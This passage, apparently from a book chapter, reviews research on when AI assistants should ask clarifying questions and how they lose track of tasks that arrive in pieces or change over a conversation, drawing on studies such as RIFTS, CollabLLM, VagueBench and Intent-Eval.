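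*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generalized the 1999 rule. In its framework, staying silent has a value of its own because the assistant can learn more and step in later. Interruptions draw on a budget for the whole interaction, and no expected benefit can justify an action the user has not authorized.

An assistant that lacks information can also search for it before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) modeled this choice. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the employee's notes settle the question of school transport, and that a search finds the answer half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance, so at some point asking her becomes the better option. The paper also showed that an agent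 with other work to do may do better by asking early, since the person can reply while the work continues.

Planning ahead takes in more than a single decision, but only covers consequences that the planner's model includes. A delayed meeting obviously wastes people's time, but if a report is slowly turning into a case for closing a bus line, somebody would first have to define what counts as a step in the wrong direction. Methods that use language models also still cover only a short way ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own estimate "myopic" because it includes only what one answer or correction would change.

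### A user worn down by questions

In LookOut's rule, asking has the same utility the fortieth time as the first, unless someone changes the numbers. Suppose repeated questions have irritated the user enough to lower both utilities of asking by 0.2, to 0.65 and 0.5. In the example without an undo, asking is now never the best choice, but a system still using the old numbers would keep asking. Even at a p of 0.6, where asking compares best with the alternatives, its expected utility is 0.59, against 0.6 for either acting or doing nothing.

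Shaikh and colleagues had a related problem with Gumbo. Too many suggestions passed the test because the rule evaluated each one as if it were the only one on the screen, so they added a limit of one suggestion a minute.

Chat assistants more often have the opposite fault of seldom asking, but agents that do ask can take up a lot of a person's attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues measured this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), using eight language models on customer-service tasks. Simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it.

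The researchers then limited the agents to one, two or three questions per task. These limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 73, 52 and 36 percent respectively, while the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score. But agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, and the limits preserved only 49, 71 and 80 percent of the improvement that came from asking. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16 percent.

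Asking more questions did not reliably help more. On telecom tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they usually found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring. However, they were reading transcripts, not answering the questions themselves during a working day. The measure also assigns the same cost to a tenth question as to an equally good first one, so it does not capture growing fatigue. A fixed limit is a crude way to account for that.

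Zhang and colleagues also had the model review each question before sending it. When the model had a stored record of the user's earlier replies, the review reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 percent and lowered the score only slightly. Without any stored memory, the review discarded good and bad questions alike, and the agents scored slightly worse than agents that took up the same amount of attention without reviewing their questions.

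## Who repairs misunderstandings in chat, and an assistant trained to ask

LookOut used a rule to decide when a question was worth asking. A quarter of a century later, Horvitz co-wrote *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), which counted the moves by which people and language models build common ground in real conversations. The assistants seldom asked anything, and users did most of the work of repairing misunderstandings.

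The team used conversations from three collections. It took 55,344 chats, one per user, from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they typed. Another 13,100 came from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service. For comparison with human assistants, the team used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one crowd worker played a customer with a task such as finding a restaurant and another played the assistant.

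### Labeling the moves

The researchers sorted messages into types of grounding act, which fall into three groups. Advancing acts move the conversation forward, disambiguating acts deal with a possible misunderstanding, and addressing acts deal with one that has already happened. An ordinary answer to a question counts as advancing by default. The examples here are invented and involve the council employee and her assistant.

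| Group | Act | Example from the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Acknowledgment | "I see, the limit is ten pages." |
| Advancing | Follow-up | "Can you add the Sunday figures?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Do you mean cost per trip or per passenger?" |
| Disambiguating | Over-response | Asked for one table, the assistant adds a summary and a recommendation |
| Addressing | Repair | "I meant passengers, not trips." |
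| Addressing | Reformulation | She makes the same request again in other words |
| Addressing | Restart | She opens a new chat within 30 minutes and tries the request again |

Over-response is in the middle group because an assistant unsure what the user wants can cover several possibilities at once, and the user then has to find the useful part.

The language model GPT-4o-mini did the labeling. To check the labels, three of the authors hand-labeled 30 dialogues containing 108 messages. They had trouble telling clarifications from follow-ups at first, but after discussing the cases and labeling again, they reached an average kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Against their final labels, the model had an average F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would mean it found every act and mislabeled none. That is accurate enough to detect large differences.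 But the hand-labeled set contained only seven clarifications, on which the model scored 0.67, so small differences in how often somebody clarified mean little.

### Who did the repairing

| | With language models | With human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that were repairs | 18% | 3% |
| Users' turns that were reformulations | 5% | 4% |
| Users' turns that were clarifications | 6% | 3% |
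| Assistants' turns that were clarifications | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants' turns that were over-responses | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Users of language models clarified three times as often as the models did and asked about sixteen times as many follow-ups. In WildChat, among people who came back more than once, 10.7 percent of sessions restarted a session from the previous half hour. Shaikh and colleagues remark that this exceeds the rate of repair within a conversation. That would be true if the repair rate were 5 percent but not if it were 18, so the paper may have switched the figures for repair and reformulation at some point. Either way, users spent a combined 23 percent of their turns on repair and reformulation with a language model, compared with 7 percent with a human assistant.

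The human assistants clarified no more often than the models, at 2 percent of turns, but they differed from the models in asking follow-ups and keeping their answers short. The tasks differed too. Somebody booking a table needs to settle only a few things, such as the day and the number of people, whereas WildChat users asked for stories, code and advice. Some of the gap in repairs must come from these harder tasks, but the study can't show how much.

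In these logs, the person did most of the noticing and correcting, and did it late, after reading the assistant's answer.

### Does one repair lead to another?

Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was an addressing act rose from 0.12 at the start to 0.30 when the turn before had been one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Good starts also predicted further progress. In WildChat, the chance of an advancing act rose from 0.32 to 0.47 after an earlier one.

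Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding. They may be right, because a wrong answer stays in the conversation and the model may build on it. But similar numbers could arise without compounding if some conversations are simply harder than others. Suppose four conversations in five are easy, with a 5 percent chance of a repair at every turn, and one in five is hard, with a 40 percent chance. The overall rate is then 12 percent. Most users who have just made a repair are in a hard conversation, so their average chance of making another is 28 percent, very close to the figure in WildChat. An early question could prevent several repairs if failures compound, but if some requests are simply hard, it helps only when it addresses what makes them hard.

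### RIFTS and the forecaster

To act before the first repair, an assistant would have to predict it. The team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on WildChat conversations in which a marker after each user message showed which group the user's next message belonged to. Given a new request, the model estimates how likely each marker is, without seeing any reply. This is hard to predict. Shown one request that was followed by a message from a given group and one that was not, the model ranked them correctly about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 51 percent.

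The researchers then used forecasters to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, keeping only requests for which the forecast was correct and confident. Some need a follow-up, such as a plea from a powerlifter who isn't ready for a meet a week away. Others need clarification, such as "I need to remove a heart" or "What causes tailbone pain?" About a quarter need neither, such as a request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust. A model passes an item if its first reply contains the right kind of question, or no question where none is needed.

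The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent. They got 96 percent of the items that needed no question right, but only about 2 percent of the items that needed one. A model that never asked questions would score 24 percent on the test set, so in effect the seven models never asked.

When the forecaster predicted trouble, the software also added an instruction to ask for clarification. When it predicted a follow-up from the user, the added instruction was to answer and then ask a follow-up question. These instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54 percent, but a forecaster of the same kind had picked the test items, so the score partly measures how well the two forecasters agree.

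RIFTS is also dated. The main release of WildChat covers April 2023 to May 2024, when its users were talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One request that supposedly needs clarification is to predict a football match, which was a problem for models that could not look anything up. An assistant with web search should check the teams' recent form instead of asking.

### Whether newer models ask more

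A November 2026 test nearly repeats the experiment on newer models. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, first looked at 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and judged that over half lacked critical information. For their benchmark, VagueBench, they took complete requests and removed information step by step. One request began as "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". They first replaced "summarize" with "work on", then removed the five bullet points and the economic focus, which left "Help me work on this article".

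On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent. On the versions that kept the details, no model asked more than 9 percent of the time. The benchmark counts an immediate answer to either version as a mistake, which seems too strict for the detailed ones. Most people asked to "work on" an article in five bullet points would write a summary, and they would usually be right. But a model that answers "Help me work on this article" without asking has to guess what kind of help the user wants.

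The most recent models seem to ask somewhat more, at least when they act as agents. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different habits. In information-finding tasks, where users most often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, and every other model in 5 percent or fewer. How often models ask also depends heavily on the setting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents a dedicated tool for questioning the user during incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

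### Why training on single replies rewards guessing

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it on preferences. People, or another model used in their place, compare two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one. Training then makes replies like the chosen ones more likely.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that assistants guess because raters judge one reply at a time. A rater has to judge a clarifying question before anybody has answered it, when it contains no information yet and the competing reply looks complete. The rater usually cannot tell if the complete reply rests on a wrong guess, because only the person who wrote the request knows what it meant. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each picked one meaning of the word "football" and answered as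 if there were no other.

Their remedy was to postpone the judgment by one exchange. A simulated user answers the model's question, the model replies again, and that reply is then compared with the direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question is preferred only when it leads to a better reply. On factual questions with several possible readings, models trained this way scored 4 to 5 percent better than models trained on single replies, and were slightly better at deciding when to ask.

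There is some direct evidence that preference training is at fault. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared models before and after each stage of training. The earlier stage, in which a model imitates good example replies, had no detectable effect on grounding acts. Preference training reduced them whichever model or method the researchers used. It is probably not the only cause, because, as Shaikh and colleagues point out, models tend to carry out instructions even before anyone trains them to. Models can still ask, though. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues simply told the open model Qwen3.5-27B to ask about missing information, it did so for 47 percent of the vaguest requests, up from 2 percent, but it also began to question 43 percent of the complete ones.

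### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the postponed judgment of replies from factual questions to longer work such as writing an article. It scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow it.

Training starts with a partial conversation and several candidate replies. For each candidate, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. The software does this three times per candidate, because the user might respond in different ways. It scores the resulting conversations, and the average is the candidate's multi-turn reward:

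MR(reply) = average of R over the simulated conversations

R = task success + engagement − min(λ × tokens, 1)

Task success is measured by comparing the result with a known goal, for instance by running tests on a program. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number serves as a measure of the user's effort in reading and typing. The constant λ sets the penalty per token, which was 0.0005 for programs and math problems and 0.0001 for documents, which vary more in length.

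Suppose, as an invented example, that a request for a program leaves one point open. If the assistant writes the program at once, the program passes its tests in one of the three simulated conversations, which average 1,600 tokens, and the judge gives 0.4 for engagement. The reward is 0.33 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.07. If the assistant first asks about the open point, the program passes in two of the three conversations, which average 1,200 tokens because there is less to redo, and the judge gives 0.7 for engagement. The reward is then 0.67 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.77, so training favors asking.

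In a real case of this pattern from the paper, a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, none of which the user had requested. The user objected to some of this, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model asked which method of splitting the user wanted and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply preferred the untrained model's answer, but the multi-turn reward was much higher for the trained model's questions.

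Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three kinds of task. In the first, the simulated user wanted a document like one of 100 Medium articles, and the score (BLEU) measured how much of the wording matched. The other two used 600 programming problems and 200 hard competition math problems. The comparison included the original Llama model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. The CollabLLM figures are for the version trained further in live simulations by comparing pairs of replies.

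| | Untrained | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: match with the goal article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Documents: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5 percent in task performance over the best alternative, but this is relative to low starting scores. The largest gain was in math, where the assistant solved 33 of 200 problems instead of 25. Interactivity rose much more, but the judge gave top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and the training had rewarded a similar quality. The interactivity gain therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but not that users were better off.

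### What people made of it

The researchers recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, story or personal statement, made some notes, and then wrote the piece over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, without knowing which.

Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people took 10.4 percent less time, or about three minutes in an average session. With CollabLLM, 57 percent of people rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared with 39 percent with the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM and the model prompted to ask questions kept rising. So asking questions does not have to take more of the user's time, although it did when the model asked because of a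 prompt. People were 15.6 percent quicker with CollabLLM than with the prompted model.

The participants' comments help explain this. One complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another found that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". A third made a milder version of the same complaint about CollabLLM, which had asked them to repeat information they had already given. An assistant that asks for what it has already been told has failed to keep track of the conversation, and its question passes that job back to the user.

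The study covers a single sitting, and participants judged their own documents. A writer may be satisfied with a piece that has drifted without her noticing.

### The price of more questions

The clearest sign of over-asking comes from a test that CollabLLM was not trained on, made up of ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 28 percent of the clear questions, compared with 10 percent for the untrained model and 4 percent for GPT-4o. On the ambiguous questions, it asked 53 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the untrained model and 15 percent for GPT-4o.

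Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many questions are ambiguous. If one in ten is, CollabLLM would ask about 5 useful clarifying questions and 25 useless ones for every hundred questions it receives. GPT-4o would ask 1 or 2 useful ones and 4 useless ones. A user who gets five useless clarifying questions for every useful one will soon stop reading them carefully, just as a busy operator stops checking a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

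Later training methods have done much better here. Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B that asked questions on 91 percent of the vaguest requests but only 5 percent of the complete ones. They rewarded each question for the missing information it brought out and for the quality of the answer it eventually led to, so a question that uncovered nothing counted against the model. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) likewise lowers the reward for every extra turn and for longer messages. Without such training, agents still waste many of their questions. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out.

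Good questions have a less obvious drawback, which *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured with 180 people. Each participant made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as buying a smart lock and having it installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of its three recommendations each broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks.

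Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, 52 percent versus 39. The effect was strongest when the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60 percent of those faulty recommendations, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was elsewhere.

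Some of this acceptance was reasonable. The recommendations followed the preferences people had just given, whereas participants who got no questions received a random choice between the options and had more reason to want changes. But there were mistakes to find, and participants pointed them out less often on the topics the assistant had asked about. Asking a question helps the assistant learn the frame, but it can also make the person less likely to notice when the work departs from it. If the council employee's assistant asked her what tone the councillors prefer and then got the tone right, she might well read the draft less critically and miss the extra six pages.

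### Learning from simulated users

Most of this evidence, and nearly all of the training, depends on language models that play the user. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and instructed it to start with vague requests, keep its effort low, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. It also had access to the finished article, so the simulated user always had a definite goal.

Real users are less orderly. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy practiced with a language model told to play a person, and another with a model trained on what WildChat users had typed. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks much like those in the CollabLLM study. The copy trained with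 the role-playing model won 51 percent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, about what chance would produce, while the copy trained with the imitation of real users won 58 percent.

The first copy did learn, as its score with its own role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But with the more realistic simulated user it scored 72.9, against 82.5 for the other copy. In a related comparison, with a role-player that opened with real requests, the gap widened as the conversation went on. These results don't overturn the CollabLLM result, which came from a different model and reward and held up with real people. But they make success with a simulated user weak evidence on its own, including the very high rates of asking on VagueBench. VagueBench's simulated user supplies a missing detail whenever the assistant asks the right question, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues regard their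 gains as probably an upper limit.

Simulated users can also mislead agents. In PersonaCUABench, 9 percent of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task they were meant to request. Agents that received such answers scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

For long work, the most serious gap is that these simulated users do not change their minds. Wu's simulated user had one finished article as its goal from the first turn to the last, and VagueBench fixes the hidden requirements in advance. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) simulates users who find out what they want as they go, which is closer to how people write reports. An assistant trained with users whose goals are fixed learns to ask what the goal is, but gets no practice with someone who changes it partway through, for example by deciding on the third day to leave out school transport.

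## Experiments in which the task arrives in pieces or changes midway

An assistant that seldom asks questions has to guess whatever the user has not mentioned yet. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much such guesses reduce accuracy when the missing facts arrive later. They took problems that language models could already solve, spread each over several messages, and counted how many the models still got right.

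In one problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt every hour, his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready. Separate messages then mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. An assistant that answers just before it hears about the melting will say 3 hours, which is correct for the facts it has. It then has to drop that answer and solve the problem again.

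### How the experiment worked

The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces. Each instruction asked for a Python function, a database query, a set of commands to other software, the answer to a school math problem, a caption for a table, or a summary of about twenty documents. Each model received every instruction in three forms: whole, as a bulleted list of the pieces in a single message, and in pieces over several turns. The researchers included the bulleted list to check whether splitting had lost any information. Models scored 95 percent as well on the list as on the original, so the new wording explains little of the results that follow.

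In most of the tasks, a cheap language model played the user. At each turn it picked the piece that best fit the conversation and rephrased it. A conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. With 15 models and ten runs of each instruction, this came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Scores were on average 39 percent lower when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 percent in math and from 93.0 to 46.0 percent in database queries. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as far as the others. These scores are out of date, because the newest of the 15 models dates from April 2025, but the method is still in use, and several of the later experiments reuse the same problems.

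### Ability and luck

A lower average can mean two different things. Suppose a model attempts each of ten instructions ten times. When each instruction arrives whole, the model solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth, so it scores 90 percent. When the instructions arrive in pieces, its score drops to 60 percent. It might now fail three of those nine every time and still solve the other six every time. Or it might still be able to solve all nine, but only in six or seven runs out of ten.

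Laban and colleagues used two measures to tell these apart. Aptitude is the score near the top of a model's ten runs of an instruction (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Both are averaged over all instructions. If the model can no longer solve three of the instructions at all, its aptitude falls from 90 to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it still solves all nine but only some of the time, its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

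The real models mostly became less reliable. Their aptitude fell by 16 percent, while their unreliability rose by 112 percent, and the best and worst runs of the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart. Models generate words partly at random, so one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it. Turning the randomness down as far as possible cut GPT-4o's unreliability to about 3 points on whole instructions, but still left it at about 30 when the instructions came in pieces.

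For someone like the council employee, one good session is therefore weak evidence about the next. Her assistant might handle a series of small changes perfectly on Monday and lose track of a similar series on Tuesday, even if she does nothing differently.

### Four suspected causes

Laban and colleagues then searched the conversations for causes and proposed four. The first is that models answered too early. In programming and math, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Some of this gap may be an artifact. Conversations stopped at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt always counted as coming in the last fifth, even if the assistant made it after only a few turns.

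Models also built on their old answers instead of starting again. Their answers got longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than those written from whole instructions. The models made less use of messages in the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where each turn brought new documents, 20 percent of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8 percent for documents from the second or third. The employee's decision to leave out school transport also came in the middle of a conversation. Longer replies were associated with lower scores in five of the six tasks, perhaps because they contain more assumptions that the model later treats as the user's requirements.

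In one smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable when an instruction came in just two pieces, so the problem can arise even in a short conversation. In another, neither model got worse at translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, because a model can translate most sentences as they come. The harm seems to occur when a new fact changes work already done. Adding Sunday figures to the bus report is more like the translation, while narrowing the report's scope is more like the melting snowballs.

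### Who should restate the task?

Because spreading out the facts might cause the trouble, the researchers tried two ways of putting them back together. In the first, the simulated user added a final message that restated everything. In the second, every message repeated all the earlier pieces along with the new one.

| How the task arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 93.0% | 86.8% |
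| As a bulleted list in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| In pieces | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| In pieces, with a final recap | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| In pieces, with a recap every turn | 65.3% | 61.8% |

For GPT-4o, the final recap recovered about half of the loss, while repetition at every turn recovered less than a fifth. The comparison unfairly favored the final recap because it gave the model an extra attempt, which might have raised the score even without the restated facts. The final recap also requires the user to know which message is the last, and the council employee will not know that until she sends off the report.

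Recapping every turn is possible but tedious. With five pieces, the user has to send 15 pieces in total instead of 5, and with twenty, 210. Software can do the copying, and in effect did so here, because repeating what somebody typed takes no judgment. Judgment is needed when the user changes her mind, because a complete list of her messages then contains both the old decision and the new one, and somebody has to remove the old one.

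The bulleted list and the final recap contained the same facts, yet GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent when the list opened the conversation and 76.6 percent when the recap came at the end of one. The main difference is that the conversation with the recap also contained the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. This division of labor is sensible if the user reads the list before pasting it, since she is the one who knows which items are out of date.

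### The assistant's own earlier replies

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality. If U stands for everything the user has written and A for the assistant's earlier replies, then on average:

P(correct answer | U and A) < P(correct answer | U)

The model recovers much of the lost accuracy when it sees only the user's side of the conversation. Each of its earlier replies contains an interpretation of the task, and the model keeps returning to that interpretation after the user has corrected it.

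*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found the same problem in real chats. It used a language model to label 150 WildChat conversations, and in about 14 percent of turns the label was that earlier replies had misled the assistant. In one conversation, the user introduced a new location in a story and the assistant confused it with the previous one. The percentage is rough because people reviewed only some of the cases the model flagged.

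An assistant can't ignore everything it has written, though. It can't follow the request "Make the second paragraph shorter" without seeing the paragraph, and after two weeks of work on a report, many of the user's messages will be about the draft. The software would have to keep the text the user is still working on and drop the guesses that went into it.

### Simulated users who never object

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, thought that Laban's team had blamed the models too much. In their view, guessing early is a reasonable response to training that rewards it. They attributed the failures to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, which the simulated users make worse by never correcting a wrong assumption. If the assistant guesses that Jay wants 40 snowballs and answers 2 hours, a real person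 would probably object that he wants 60. The simulated user may instead mention Jay's sister, which the assistant can easily take as a sign that 40 was right.

To fix this, they added a second language model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request. The assistant sees only this request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. One rule was to take facts only from the user and ignore what the assistant had said.

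The tests covered programming, database queries, software commands and math. GPT-5.2 solved more than 90 percent of the tasks when it received them whole, 48.5 percent when they came in pieces, and 72.6 percent when they came in pieces and it had the mediator's help. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 86.9, 53.6 and 73.9 percent. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini only slightly. A summary of the conversation raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7 percent, and a memory tool that stored facts and retrieved them when relevant raised it to 56.5 percent.

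The criticism of the simulated users is fair, but the mediator's success does not show that their behavior caused the failures. The mediator works only with what is already in the conversation. If it can recover more than half of the loss, the assistant had most of the facts it needed and was using them badly. That fits the evidence about misleading earlier replies at least as well as it fits the criticism. A more direct test would let the simulated user object to wrong assumptions and measure how much of the loss disappeared.

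In this arrangement, the mediator keeps track of the overall task for both parties, but neither can see how well it does so. If it misread the employee's decision about school transport, the assistant would carry out the wrong request and she would see only the finished section. The product could show her each rewritten request before the assistant acts on it, but she would then have more to read.

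### Something mentioned but not in force

In all of these tests, users only add information. Real users also change their minds, or consider a change and decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirements that are still in force "active intent". Its test, Intent-Eval, checks whether models can tell these requirements apart from everything else that has come up in the conversation.

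In one of its problems, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. After the user mentions the 4 bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways. The last column shows the average accuracy of eight models on all 414 tasks.

| Version | What the user does next | Correct answer | Accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goes on to the weight and the price | $300 | 55.4% |
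| Neutral | Asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.0% |
| Revised | Suggests 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.9% |
| Retained | Suggests 2 bags, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.4% |

The same models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 91.7 percent of the tasks when they got everything in one message. Most of the fall to 47.4 percent came from splitting the task, which lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, rather than from changes of mind. Discussing a requirement without changing it lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points, and a rejected change lowered it by a further 3.6. This last drop is small, but it occurred even though the user ended up wanting exactly what she wanted at the start. A rejected afterthought also lowered accuracy when the whole task was in a single message, to 84.2 percent.

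Individual models often departed from the average. Over all the tasks, Sonnet 5 solved 95 percent in one message, 61 percent in pieces, 62 percent after an accepted change and 58 percent after a rejected one. Its lowest score, 54 percent, came after the neutral questions, and that drop was entirely in programming. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved at least 85 percent of the programming tasks in every version. But another of the eight models solved 99 percent of them in pieces and only 44 percent after an accepted change, even though the change only renamed the function.

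When the database tasks came in pieces, five of the eight models, ranging from the fairly small open model Gemma 4 26B to Sonnet 5, scored 42 or 43 percent. Models of such different ability would not normally score so similarly, so something in the test itself, such as how the simulated user words a request or which columns the checker expects, may cause many of the failures. The comparison between the four versions is more reliable than the overall scores because the versions share the same tasks and checker.

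### Mentioned-as-in-effect confusion

Chen and colleagues suspect that models often treat a requirement as in force simply because someone mentioned it, which they call "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion". In one conversation, Jairus earned $0.80 a task and Jenny $0.50, and each did 20 tasks, so Jairus earned $6 more. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then decided against it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered $8. In another conversation, the user raised a car payment from 20 to 21 percent of a paycheck, and Sonnet 5 kept using 20.

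To see how common this was, the researchers looked at tasks that a model solved in the original version but failed after a proposed change. The rejected content appeared in 60 percent of the wrong answers when the user had rejected the change, and the old requirement appeared in 31 percent when the user had accepted it. The search covered explanations and comments as well as results, so it would also catch an answer that mentioned the rejected value without using it. The other 40 percent of the errors after a rejection contained no trace of the proposal, so there must be other causes too.

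In tests with four open models, average accuracy fell from 47.6 percent with no proposals to 32.2 percent after one rejected proposal and 26.8 percent after four. With the same number of messages containing neutral questions instead, it fell only to 39.5 percent. Further questions after the user had decided did not restore accuracy, which usually fell slightly further.

People writing reports often try out ideas and drop them. The employee might have asked in the first week for the strongest argument for closing the bus line, read it, and told the assistant not to use it. The argument would remain in the conversation, and these results suggest that it could still affect later sections. A report meant to be neutral might then read like a case for closure. She would do better to explore such an idea in a separate conversation.

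### Switching to a different task

People also move from one task to a related one. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested this and two other kinds of change. Their simulated user might reveal a new fact, revise an old one (moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it).

They constructed each conversation backward. It ends with a problem from an existing benchmark, so the correct final answer is known, and a language model invents the earlier facts and tasks that lead up to it. In the main test, each kind of change happened twice, for a total of seven turns. GPT-5.5 got the following scores:

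| Task | One message | Six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School math | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Searching for information | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Repairing software | 86.0% | 80.0% |

Some models lost almost nothing in software repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86 to 84 percent, or one task out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76. Three others fell to zero, including GPT-5.1, which had scored 72. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents used up their limit of 100 actions per turn, mostly by searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200 because it tended to run out of actions. The zeros and DeepSeek's unchanged score therefore depend partly on how many actions the researchers allowed.

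Switching tasks was usually the hardest change. In math, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent after two new facts, 97 after two revisions and 87.5 after two switches. New facts lowered its score by three points, much less than in the other experiments, but here the user added facts only twice and signaled them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". People who clearly announce a change may avoid much of the loss.

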